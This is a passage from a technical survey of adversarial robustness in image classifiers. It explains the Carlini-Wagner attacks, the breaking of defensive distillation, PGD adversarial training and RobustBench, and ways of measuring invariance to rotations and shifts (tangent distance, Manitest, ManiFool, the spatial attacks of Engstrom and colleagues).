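A month later Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, presented three new attacks, for the l2 and l-infinity distances and for l0, which counts how many pixels have changed. The l2 attack is the basis of the other two. Like the L-BFGS attack, it looks for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen label t, with a function M in place of the condition on the label:

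$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,M(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

The main novelty is the choice of M. Szegedy and colleagues had used cross-entropy. Carlini and Wagner tested seven functions and settled on one that compares the logits directly:

$$M(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The inner expression is the highest logit among the other labels minus the target label's logit. If the target has a logit of 2 and the highest other logit is 7, M is 5. M falls as this gap narrows and reaches 0 when the two logits are equal. With κ = 0, M then stays at 0, so the optimiser stops trying to increase the target's lead and concentrates on shrinking the change to the image. With κ = 20, the optimiser continues to increase the lead until it reaches 20. A higher confidence parameter κ thus lets the attacker produce an image that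 the network misclassifies by a wider margin, but this requires a larger change.

In a test on MNIST with random target labels, the logit margin and cross-entropy both always succeeded, with average l2 changes of 3.47 and 4.35 respectively. Three functions based on the final probabilities worked on only 44% to 55% of the images. Carlini and Wagner attributed the weaker results to the balance between the two terms. Near the original image, the slope of a poorly chosen function can be around a millionth, so c must be enormous for the image to move at all. Close to the boundary, the slope is hundreds of thousands of times steeper, so the same c drives the image towards the target label regardless of distance.

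The pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after each step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping them inside the formula creates flat regions where a pixel that has gone too far gets no signal to come back. Carlini and Wagner avoid both problems by introducing a new variable s for each pixel value and setting

$$x+\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(s)+1\big).$$

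The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side lies between 0 and 1. Setting s = 0 gives mid-grey, s = 2 gives 0.98, and s = −2 gives 0.02. The optimiser can change s by any amount and still produce a valid image.

The constant c here multiplies the label term instead of the size of the change. On MNIST the attack rarely worked with c below 0.1 and always worked with c above 1, but the changes grew as c increased. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to look for the smallest c that succeeds, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. In their tests of the seven functions they ran 20 rounds of this search, each with 10,000 steps of Adam, a common optimiser that adapts its step size. They also start from several random points near the image, in case one run gets stuck, and round the result to whole pixel values from 0 to 255 before counting it as a success.

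The Carlini-Wagner l2 attack caused untargeted errors with smaller changes than DeepFool: 1.36 against 2.11 on MNIST, 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 against 0.91 on ImageNet. It was also 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier attacks, though it never took more than a few minutes per image.

The l-infinity distance needed a different approach, because it depends only on the largest change. When an optimiser reduces one pixel's change, another pixel's change often grows, and the optimiser ends up going back and forth between the two. The attack penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by a tenth each time all changes fit below it. On ImageNet photographs it reached a random target label every time, with an average l-infinity change of 0.006, or about one and a half steps out of 255. The fast gradient sign method reached the target on 2% of the photographs.

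### What the break taught about testing a defence

All three Carlini-Wagner attacks succeeded on every image against distilled networks. They use the logits, so rounding in the softmax does not affect them. Distillation raised the average l2 change needed to reach a random target from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner call this benefit marginal. The change needed on CIFAR-10 nearly doubled, but 0.60 is still only about a third of the largest l2 change possible with a per-pixel budget of 8/255.

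The temperature experiments are the clearest evidence that the original result came from a weak attack rather than a robust network. Papernot and colleagues found that the attack's success rate on MNIST fell as the temperature rose, from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner saw the same decline when they repeated the older attack. With their own l2 attack, the temperature had practically no relation to the size of the change needed to fool the network (a correlation of −0.05).

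The older attacks also failed for different reasons, so no single fix to them would have exposed the weakness. L-BFGS worked again once the attacker divided the logits by T, which restored the gradient. Papernot and colleagues had used an attack that alters the most influential pixels one pair at a time. Switching it to the logits avoided the rounding problem, but it then gave too much weight to changes in labels that the network would not predict anyway. The fast gradient sign method still failed after the division by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

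An attacker could also avoid using the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples on an ordinary network and raised κ to make that network more confident in the wrong label. At κ = 40, nearly all of these images also fooled the distilled network. A κ of 20 was enough for transfer between two ordinary networks trained on different halves of the data, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder.

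Carlini and Wagner argue that an attack can only give an upper bound on robustness. If it finds an adversarial example at a distance of 2, the nearest one is at most 2 away but may be much closer. A lower bound requires a proof. A failed attack is little evidence of robustness unless the attack is strong, so they recommend testing every defence directly with a powerful attack, then checking that high-confidence adversarial examples from an undefended network do not transfer to the defended one. Papernot and colleagues later revised defensive distillation to deal with the numerical problems, according to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*.

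### PGD and the min-max problem

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attacks search for the smallest change that works. Mądry and colleagues fixed the budget instead and asked how high the attacker could push the loss within it. They then put this attack inside the training problem:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(w, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem for one image, and 𝔼 is the average over images and their labels. In the outer part, the defender picks the weights w that minimize the average worst-case loss. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. The form is appealing for security because if the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no change in S can fool the network on that image, whichever attack produces it. That guarantee depends on finding the true maximum, but for a neural network the inner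 problem has many local maxima.

The attack they used was projected gradient descent, or PGD, which for the l-infinity distance repeats the fast gradient sign step with a smaller size α:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w, x^k, y)\big)\Big).$$

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. Under an l-infinity budget, this means clipping each pixel value separately. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 out of 255, the budget is 8 and the step size 2. If the attack starts this pixel at 105 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it moves to 107, then to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes direction. (The "descent" in the name is on the negative of the loss, so the loss itself goes up.)

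Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced a multi-step version of the fast gradient sign method in 2016, and in Carlini and Wagner's tests it performed almost as well as their own l-infinity attack. Mądry and colleagues started each PGD run at a random point inside the allowed set. For five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 such points. The runs ended at images about as far apart as two random points in the set, but their final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers.

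If this holds generally, an attacker loses little by reaching one peak instead of another. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network trained to resist PGD should resist all first-order attacks. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could still exist. The conjecture also assumes that the network's gradients are useful to an attacker, and the distilled networks had shown that they may not be.

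Training alternates between the two parts of the problem. PGD generates attacked versions of each batch of images, and an ordinary training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. By Danskin's theorem, this also lowers the worst-case loss, even though the worst change to each image shifts as the weights move, provided the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition quite holds for the networks tested, but their worst-case loss fell consistently during training.

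The same method with one-step attacks did not work at large budgets. Networks trained on fast gradient sign images learned to handle only that narrow set of images and had no resistance to PGD. The 17.9% error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues may have hidden the same weakness. *DeepFool* gave overly large changes as the explanation, but Mądry and colleagues got robust networks by training on images attacked with the full budget, so the weakness of a single step probably mattered as well as its size.

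Network size also affected whether PGD training worked. A straight line that separates two groups of points may still cut through the small squares around them that contain all the perturbations allowed by an l-infinity budget. Separating the squares takes a more complicated boundary, which can require a larger network. Very small MNIST networks that learned to classify digits well from ordinary images predicted the same digit for every image when trained with PGD.

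For the main experiments, Mądry and colleagues trained with 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting networks under different attacks:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (natural accuracy) | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD, strongest version tested | 89.3% | 45.8% |
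| PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| PGD images made on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The strongest version of the attack used 100 steps and 20 random restarts on MNIST, and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. The improvement from adversarial training was very large, since an ordinarily trained MNIST network of the same design fell from 99.2% to 6.4% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method alone. On CIFAR-10, however, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images, which was 95.2% for the larger of the two network designs after ordinary training. The protection also depended on the perturbation budget used in training, and on MNIST accuracy dropped sharply soon after perturbations exceeded 0.3.

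Each robust accuracy figure is an upper bound in Carlini and Wagner's sense. Measured robust accuracy for the same CIFAR-10 network falls from 56.1% to 45.8% as the attack improves. Mądry and colleagues published their networks and challenged others to attack them.

### L-infinity robustness since then

The scores from 2017 are now a historical baseline. The usual test today is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them as two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size; FAB, a targeted attack that looks for the smallest change; and Square Attack, which uses only queries. Because the settings are fixed, a defender can no longer pick a weak attack, on purpose or by accident.

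Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. The best CIFAR-10 network listed for a budget of 8/255 has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered images. This very large network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also reports it as first in the ranking. An ordinary network in the same table has an accuracy of 94.78% on unaltered images and a robust accuracy of 0.00%.

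Sources disagree about the top place. The second entry uses *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training to block small variations of each internal feature around its average, so that an attacker cannot exploit them. RobustBench gives this network 73.10%, but *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives it 75.28% and calls it the most robust. On either figure, an attacker can still make the best networks fail on about a quarter of the test images with barely visible changes.

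Progress has slowed. The best entry from 2019 scores 59.53% and the best from 2020 scores 65.87%, a gain of more than six points in one year. Over the next four years, the best score rose by less than eight points. The 98 CIFAR-10 networks that Bunzel took from this part of the ranking date from 2018 to 2024.

Robust networks still do worse on unaltered images, and Bunzel argues that most papers hide this by not reporting the accuracy of an undefended network. The 98 networks average 87.49% accuracy on these images, which is 12 percentage points below the best undefended classifier and 7.6 points below undefended networks of the same or similar design. The ten most robust networks do better but are still 5.9 points below the best undefended classifier.

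RobustBench's entry rules also reflect the lesson of defensive distillation. Croce and colleagues accept only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness, and run no optimisation while classifying. They explain that defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust. They also welcome attacks tailored to a particular defence, in case researchers begin designing networks to pass AutoAttack.

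A high rank is weak evidence of how well a network handles changes outside the budget. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network classified 74.4% of heavily fogged CIFAR-10 images correctly, while three networks with l-infinity training classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across the common kinds of image damage they test.

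### Gradients, with every pixel in place

DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and PGD optimise different things, but all three change pixel values without moving any pixels. DeepFool measures the size of the change, Carlini and Wagner add that size to the quantity they minimise, and PGD clips each value to a fixed range.

All three also show how much an attacker gains from following gradients in repeated steps with a suitable loss, instead of taking one large step. The approach does not depend on pixel distance. Mądry and colleagues wrote their training problem for any set S of allowed changes, with the l-infinity distance as one example, and named better measures of visual similarity as an important direction for research.

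## 2015 to 2017: measuring how much rotation or shift a classifier tolerates

In July 2015, two of the three researchers who would publish DeepFool four months later introduced a method for finding the smallest rotation, shift or resizing that changes a classifier's prediction. They presented it as a way to measure invariance, not as an attack. Handwriting recognition researchers had studied how well classifiers handle moved content long before anyone spoke of adversarial examples.

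### Tangent distance and the invariance of single units

*Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance* (Simard, Le Cun and Denker, 1992) deals with classifiers that label a digit by finding the most similar stored digits. Its opening example compares a handwritten 9 with a stored 9 and a stored 4. The 4 is closer pixel by pixel, although the stored 9 would match well after a slight rotation and some thickening of the lines.

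An image can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per pixel. As a digit rotates, its point traces a curve, and with several kinds of movement the curve becomes a surface, which mathematicians call a manifold. Ideally, the classifier would use the shortest distance between the surfaces of the two digits. But these surfaces bend sharply (when a 3 moves upwards, the pixel at the top middle switches between black and white three times) and have no convenient formula. Simard and colleagues replaced each surface with the flat plane that touches it at the unaltered digit. The tangent distance between digits E and P is then

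$$D(E,P) = \min_{a,\,b}\; \|(E + L_E\,a) - (P + L_P\,b)\|_2^2.$$

Each column of L is a tangent vector, which lists how fast every pixel value changes as the digit starts to turn, shift or stretch. The lists a and b contain the amount of each movement, and finding the best amounts is an ordinary least-squares problem.

For a 16 by 16 digit, the tangent distance stayed very small for shifts of up to two pixels, while the Euclidean distance grew as soon as the digit shifted. On digits from US mail, choosing the nearest stored digit gave an error rate of 2.6% with tangent distance and 5.9% with Euclidean distance. The group's best neural network had an error rate of 3.3%. Part of the gain from tangent distance came from a tangent vector for line thickness, which does not move the digit as a shift or rotation does, but the error rate without it was still only 3.3%. Simard and colleagues did not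 want complete invariance, because a 6 that is rotated far enough becomes a 9.

In *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009) measured the invariance of individual hidden units, five years before Ian Goodfellow's work on the fast gradient sign method. They set a threshold for each unit so that it fired on about 1% of random inputs. They took the inputs that activated the unit most strongly, transformed them, and counted how often it still fired. The score is this rate divided by 1%, so a unit that fires on 30% of the transformed inputs scores 30.

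In a network with built-in convolution and pooling, the score for shifts in natural videos rose from 15.2 in the first layer to 23.0 in the second, and the score for objects turning in depth rose from 10.7 to 19.3. Networks without convolution and pooling improved only modestly with extra layers. The scores measure how features behave on average, so a network with high scores may still change its answer when a particular image is rotated slightly.

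### Manitest: the shortest path to a different label

Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, wanted a measure that would work for any classifier and for several kinds of movement at once. Let x_τ be the image x after a transformation τ, and let e be the transformation that leaves everything in place. They defined the invariance score of a classifier f at x as

$$\Delta(x) = \min_{\tau}\; \frac{d(e,\tau)}{\|x\|_2} \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x_\tau) \neq f(x),$$

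where d is a distance between transformations. The average over many images is the classifier's overall score, and a higher score means that it tolerates more movement. Fawzi and Frossard noted the similarity to the smallest-change problem of Szegedy and colleagues. The difference is that the search covers only transformations.

The choice of d takes some care. Comparing the parameters directly does not work, because there is no natural way to convert degrees of rotation into pixels of shift. The l2 distance between the original and the transformed image puts all transformations on one scale, but it stops growing too soon. Suppose a row of black pixels (0) contains one white pixel (1). Moving the white pixel one place changes two values by 1, so the l2 distance is the square root of 2, or about 1.41. Moving it ten places also changes only two values by 1, so the distance is still 1.41.

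Fawzi and Frossard give a similar example with an object and two moved copies. One copy is shifted slightly, and the other is shifted and rotated a lot. Neither overlaps the original, and both are equally far from it in l2 distance. A classifier that recognises the second copy deserves a higher score than one that recognises only the first, but a score based on l2 distance would be the same for both.

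They therefore measured the distance along the way. The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path from the original to the transformed image that passes only through transformed versions of the original. If γ(t) is the transformation reached at time t, the length of a path is

$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \Big\| \frac{d}{dt}\, x_{\gamma(t)} \Big\|_2 \, dt,$$

which adds up the small l2 changes between one image and the next. In the example, every pixel of movement adds 1.41, so moving the white pixel ten places gives a distance of 14.1.

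Manitest searches for the path on a grid of transformations. In the experiments, neighbouring grid points differed by half a pixel of shift, 9 degrees of rotation or 0.1 in scale. The search uses the Fast Marching method, a relative of Dijkstra's algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network of roads:

1. Give the unaltered image a distance of zero and every other grid point a distance of infinity.
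2. Pick the point with the smallest distance that the search has not yet settled, and fix its distance.
3. Classify the image with that transformation. If the label has changed, stop.
4. Otherwise, update the distances of the neighbouring points and return to step 2.

Dijkstra's algorithm only allows routes along the lines of the grid. Fast Marching also allows routes that cut between two settled neighbours, so it doesn't overestimate diagonal distances. Because the search settles points in order of distance, the first label change it finds is the nearest one on the grid, apart from small errors in the distances. The search needs only the classifier's labels, so it works without gradients or full access to the model.

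The drawback is that the number of grid points grows quickly with the number of parameters. With ten values per parameter, two parameters give 100 combinations, four give 10,000 and six give a million. The work at each point also grows, since a point has more neighbours and more possible paths between them. Fawzi and Frossard considered this acceptable for up to about six parameters. The grid can also miss failures that fall between its points. A classifier that fails after a rotation of 5 degrees but recovers by 9 would look more tolerant than it is if no grid point lay in that range.

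### Scores for digits and photographs

Fawzi and Frossard compared four classifiers on MNIST. Two were support vector machines (SVMs), one linear and one with an RBF kernel, which compares each image with stored training images. The third was a two-layer convolutional network. The fourth used a scattering transform, a fixed series of filters designed to be insensitive to shifts and deformations.

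| | Linear SVM | RBF SVM | Convolutional network | Scattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on test digits | 8.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Score for shifts | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Score for rotation and resizing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Score for all three combined | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The similarity group, in the bottom row, combines shifts, rotations and resizing. Its scores are the lowest because a search with more kinds of movement can find a shorter path to a different label. The table also shows that similarly accurate classifiers can differ in invariance. The convolutional network and the scattering classifier make almost the same number of errors, but the scattering classifier tolerates noticeably more shift.

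Data augmentation raised the RBF SVM's score by about 50%. Fawzi and Frossard added randomly transformed digits to the training set, with shifts of up to 3 pixels, rotations of up to 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) and scales between 0.7 and 1.3. The SVM overtook the convolutional network, which had trained without augmentation, and came close to the scattering classifier. It had no built-in tolerance for movement, but it learned about as much from examples as the other two got from their design. The scores were measured on training images, though, so they may be somewhat too high.

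On CIFAR-10, the researchers tested convolutional networks with one, two and three layers, whose error rates were 35.6%, 25.0% and 22.7%. Invariance increased with each layer for every group of transformations. The third layer reduced the error rate by only 2.3 percentage points but greatly raised the invariance score.

The three-layer network was still fragile. For images with an average robustness score or lower, the smallest transformation that changed the network's label was hardly visible. The most robust images required a transformation that was easy to see, although a person would probably still recognise the object. These spatial adversarial examples on natural images appeared less than two years after the first adversarial pixel changes to photographs.

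In a 2016 follow-up, *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, Fawzi and Frossard studied the whole range of transformations that cause errors, rather than just the nearest one. They randomly sampled these transformations, which also let them map the regions where a classifier fails.

### ManiFool: following the gradient through transformed images

Searching a grid was too slow for large networks and many parameters. In November 2017, Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proposed ManiFool in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*. It uses the classifier's gradient to choose the next movement. The method is similar to DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard had also worked on, but it transforms the image instead of changing pixels separately.

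Let f(x) now be a score that is positive for the original of two labels. Following −∇f, as DeepFool does, changes each pixel separately, and the result is usually not a rotated or shifted version of anything. ManiFool looks for the available movement that comes closest. Let J be a matrix whose columns are the tangent vectors of the current image, one per parameter, as in tangent distance. The amounts u of each movement are

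$$u = -(J^{T}J)^{-1}J^{T}\,\nabla f(x).$$

This is again a least-squares solution, which makes the combined effect Ju as close as possible to −∇f. Ju is therefore the projection of −∇f onto the tangent space.

Suppose an image has three pixels, the gradient of the score is (2, −4, 5), and a small shift to the right changes the pixels at the rates (1, −1, 0). Then JᵀJ is 2, Jᵀ∇f is 2 + 4 = 6, and u is −3. The negative sign means the image should move left, and moving it a tenth of a pixel lowers the score by about 0.6. The third pixel has the largest gradient and would matter most to a pixel attack, but it has no effect here because the shift leaves it unchanged.

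Adding Ju to the pixel values would still take the image off the curved surface of transformed versions, because the tangent plane only touches that surface. ManiFool therefore turns u into an actual transformation and applies it to the image, a step known as a retraction:

$$\tau = \exp\Big(\sum_j u_j G_j\Big).$$

Each G_j is a small matrix that describes how one kind of movement begins. Taking the matrix exponential is like applying many tiny movements in a row. For rotation, it gives the sines and cosines of an ordinary turn, whereas a single straight step would also enlarge the image. ManiFool repeats the procedure from the new image, then combines all the transformations into one. Kanbak and colleagues also chose each step size to lower the score as much as possible and carried over part of the previous step as momentum, which made the search less likely to get stuck.

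With more than two labels, ManiFool runs separately for each alternative label, using the original label's score minus the alternative's score as f. A run ends as soon as the classifier gives any new label. Of the transformations found, ManiFool keeps the one with the smallest geodesic distance. A full run for every alternative takes more computation than DeepFool's estimates, so Kanbak and colleagues limited the runs to the most probable alternative labels.

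They also needed a cheaper way to compute the geodesic distance. They assumed that the shortest path was the direct one, cut it into small pieces and added up the l2 lengths. A comparison on 1,000 MNIST digits, with a two-layer convolutional network, measured the results of both methods in this way:

| Transformations | ManiFool score | Time per image | Manitest score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
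| Shift (2 parameters) | 1.68 | 2.6 s | 1.54 | 2.7 s |
| Shift and rotation (3) | 1.40 | 3.6 s | 1.33 | 23.9 s |
| Shift and resizing (3) | 1.41 | 6.2 s | 1.32 | 34.6 s |
| All three (4) | 1.26 | 3.1 s | 1.25 | 29.5 s |

ManiFool's transformations were 1% to 9% longer than Manitest's, so it slightly overestimated the size of the smallest transformation that changes the label, but it ran about six to ten times faster with three or four parameters. Manitest's time did not rise between three and four parameters here, probably because the extra parameter let it reach a label change sooner. Like any attack, ManiFool gives only an upper bound on robustness. Engstrom and colleagues soon raised doubts about gradient searches over rotations and shifts.

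Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, traced a weakness of tangent vectors to bilinear interpolation. Before an image moves, every sampling point sits exactly on a pixel, where the slope of the interpolated brightness can change abruptly. For example, a white pixel on a black row gets darker whether the content moves left or right, and no linear formula can represent a change with the same sign in both directions.

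Adding separate corrections for rotation and shift does not fully solve this. If the rotation moves a reading point 0.3 pixels right and the shift moves it 0.3 pixels left, the movements cancel and the white pixel stays white, but the sum counts the darkening twice. Bounja and Sakat calculated the effect of the combined movement. Compared with adding separate corrections, this reduced the typical error in predicting the score gap between two labels by about 40% on CIFAR-10 and 43% on a set of ImageNet-style photographs.

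The benefit for predicting labels was smaller. On 256 photographs, the share of wrong predictions about whether a transformation would change the label fell from 11.97% to 10.23%. Such errors could make ManiFool choose a poor direction, but they do not build up in the image because ManiFool applies the real transformation after every step.

### ImageNet networks and training on the worst transformations

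ManiFool was fast enough for Kanbak and colleagues to test large ImageNet networks, which they believed nobody had done quantitatively before. They tested networks from the AlexNet, VGG and ResNet families on 5,000 photographs. Small and sometimes imperceptible transformations fooled the networks. In one example, AlexNet correctly classified a sorrel horse but labelled it a basset hound after an invisible change to the image.

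Within the VGG and ResNet families, deeper networks were more invariant, as Fawzi and Frossard had found on a smaller scale. Across families, neither depth nor the number of weights alone determined invariance. ResNet-18 was less invariant than the shallower VGG-16, and VGG-16 was less invariant than ResNet-50 despite having more weights.

Kanbak and colleagues also measured robustness to random transformations, as the geodesic distance at which half of the transformations change the label. The two measures were correlated, but the networks ranked somewhat differently on each. For example, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 withstood random transformations better than the VGG networks did.

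Training on the transformations that ManiFool found made a network more robust. Kanbak and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and continued its training with three kinds of images. The transformations were affine, which adds stretching and shearing to shifts and rotations. After one extra pass through the data, the scores were:

| Extra training | Invariance score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.13 |
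| Unaltered images | 1.10 |
| Random transformations | 1.55 |
| ManiFool transformations | 1.78 |

The random transformations, which had the same geodesic distance as the median ManiFool transformation, still provided almost two thirds of the gain. In the early pixel experiments, by contrast, training on random noise gave almost no protection. The difference is probably because an affine transformation has only six parameters, so random draws cover the possibilities far better than they do with thousands of pixel values.

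Training on the worst cases also helped against random transformations. At a distance of 2.5, the misclassification rate fell by more than 20%, while accuracy on unaltered test images dropped by 0.6%. However, the scores in the table come from the same search method that produced the training images, and another attack might find shorter transformations.

Paschali, Simson and colleagues (2019) later applied the idea to medical images in *Data Augmentation with Manifold Exploring Geometric Transformations for Increased Performance and Robustness*. They moved each training image towards the decision boundary, stepped back just before the label changed, and mixed the results with an equal number of originals. A ResNet trained this way classified photographs of skin lesions with 81.3% accuracy, compared with 78.6% for the usual random augmentation. The gap was wider under random affine transformations,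 at 79.0% against 69.6%.

Their usual augmentation used only rotations and mirror images, so some of that wider gap may come from training on more kinds of transformation rather than on worse ones. The improvement on unaltered images was also less consistent for mammograms, ranging from zero to 1.7 percentage points depending on the network.

### Reading the score

Geodesic distance measures shifts, rotations and mixtures of the two on the same scale, which neither degrees nor pixels can do. It is also useful for comparing classifiers on the same images. It is harder to use for determining how far a camera may tilt before the classifier fails.

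A vertical white line on a black background shows why. If the line is one pixel wide, each pixel of sideways movement adds 1.41 to the score, as with the single white pixel. If it is three pixels wide, the same movement changes as many pixel values, but the image has a greater l2 length. Dividing by that length means each pixel of movement adds only 0.82. A score of 1.7, the convolutional network's result for shifts on MNIST, would mean a shift of 1.2 pixels for the thin line and 2.1 for the thick one. Real digits have curves and soft edges, so the conversion from score to pixels varies from digit to digit.

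This weakens one of Fawzi and Frossard's conclusions. They took the much lower scores on CIFAR-10 as a sign that invariance is harder to achieve there than on MNIST. But a photograph with smooth surfaces and a bright background changes less per pixel of movement, relative to its length, than a thin white digit on black. It would therefore score lower even if both classifiers failed at the same shift. The nearly invisible transformations in their pictures are better evidence that the CIFAR-10 network was fragile.

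Neither method checks whether a person would still give the transformed image its original label. This hardly matters when the score is low, because the image has moved only slightly. But if a digit classifier tolerates very large rotations, its score could be the angle at which a 6 has turned into a 9 and the classifier is right to change its label.

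## December 2017: a few random rotations and shifts are enough

Manitest and ManiFool look for the smallest movement that changes a classifier's answer. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, instead fixed a range of rotations and shifts. They let an attacker choose any movement within that range and counted how many test images the network still classified correctly. This gives a robust accuracy, as in the PGD experiments, but the limits are in degrees of rotation and pixels of shift. The attacker hardly needed to search, since trying ten random movements per image cut the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 93% to 20%.

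The paper first appeared in December 2017 and was published at ICML in 2019 as *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. The original title and abstract stress how easy the attack is. The later abstract gives more weight to defences and to the failure of gradient-based search, which Engstrom and colleagues took as a sign that spatial robustness is a fundamentally different problem from pixel robustness. In a short workshop paper under the original title, Engstrom, Schmidt and colleagues tested only MNIST networks. That paper does not cite Manitest, but the longer versions credit Fawzi and Frossard with first observing that small rotations and shifts fool neural networks.

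### The range and the three attacks

The attacker may rotate an image by up to 30 degrees either way and shift it by up to roughly 10% of its size in each direction. The shift limit is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet, where the photographs are 299 pixels wide and the limit is closer to 8%. Black pixels fill the space left at the borders.

Engstrom and colleagues searched this range in three ways. Their first-order attack is PGD applied to the angle and the two displacements instead of the pixel values. It starts from a random rotation and shift and takes 200 steps in the direction that raises the loss. Each step is one hundredth of the range, so 200 steps are enough to cross it twice.

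Grid search tries every combination of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, for a total of 775. Neighbouring angles are 2 degrees apart, and neighbouring shifts are 1.5 pixels apart on the small images. An exhaustive search like this is infeasible for pixel attacks, because even with only two allowed values for each of the 784 pixels in a digit, the grid would have about 10²³⁶ points.

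Worst-of-k draws k random movements and keeps the one with the highest loss. Engstrom and colleagues mostly used k = 10. As k grows, the attack approaches a full search. Neither this attack nor grid search needs the network's gradients, so both work with query access alone. The attacker can also choose all ten movements in advance, because they don't depend on the network's earlier outputs.

The table shows the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks under each attack. The MNIST network is a small convolutional one, and the other two are ResNets, a standard design for deep image classifiers.

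| Dataset | Unaltered | One random movement | First-order | Worst-of-10 | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

Grid search lowers accuracy by 73 percentage points on MNIST, 90 on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. But the introduction to the 2017 paper gives the range of these drops as 34% to 90%, and *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, repeats the 34% figure. The survey adds that the networks failed even though they were trained on images with such transformations. That is only partly true of the networks in the table, because the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were trained on randomly shifted or cropped images but not on rotated ones.

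The workshop paper reports an even lower accuracy on MNIST. Its grid of 4,900 points, with one-pixel steps and 100 angles, cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 0.01%. The finer grid probably accounts for some of the difference from 26.0%, because it can find failures between the points of the coarser one. But the network was also weaker. A single random movement, which doesn't depend on the grid, reduced its accuracy to 81.9%, compared with 94.2% for the network in the table.

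The later MNIST network ended by averaging each filter's responses over the whole image and had no fully connected layer. Averaging discards most of the information about where a response occurred. In experiments with other networks, *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) found that such averaging greatly improves robustness to shifts but not to rotation.

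### Why ten tries go so far

Suppose that a share p of the allowed movements makes a network misclassify a given image. One random try then fails to fool it with probability 1 − p, and k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The attacker therefore succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

An image can be an easy target even when most movements are harmless. If 5% of the movements fool the network, at least one of ten random tries succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. If 20% do, the probability rises to 0.89.

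The number of movements that fool the network varies widely between images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a single random movement is 60.9%, so about 39% of random tries fool the network. If every image had the same 39% chance of being misclassified, the network would classify less than 1% of images (0.609¹⁰) correctly in all of ten random tries. The measured figure is 20.1%, so the network must misclassify some images under far more than 39% of movements and others hardly ever.

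Many MNIST digits fail at only a small share of the grid points. Only about 10% of the digits that the network normally gets right fail at a fifth or more of them. Ten random tries lower accuracy by 26 percentage points, but the full grid lowers it by 73, so nearly half the digits can be made to fail by a rotation and shift that ten tries usually miss. For example, a digit that fails at 8 of the 775 grid points survives ten random tries about nine times out of ten.

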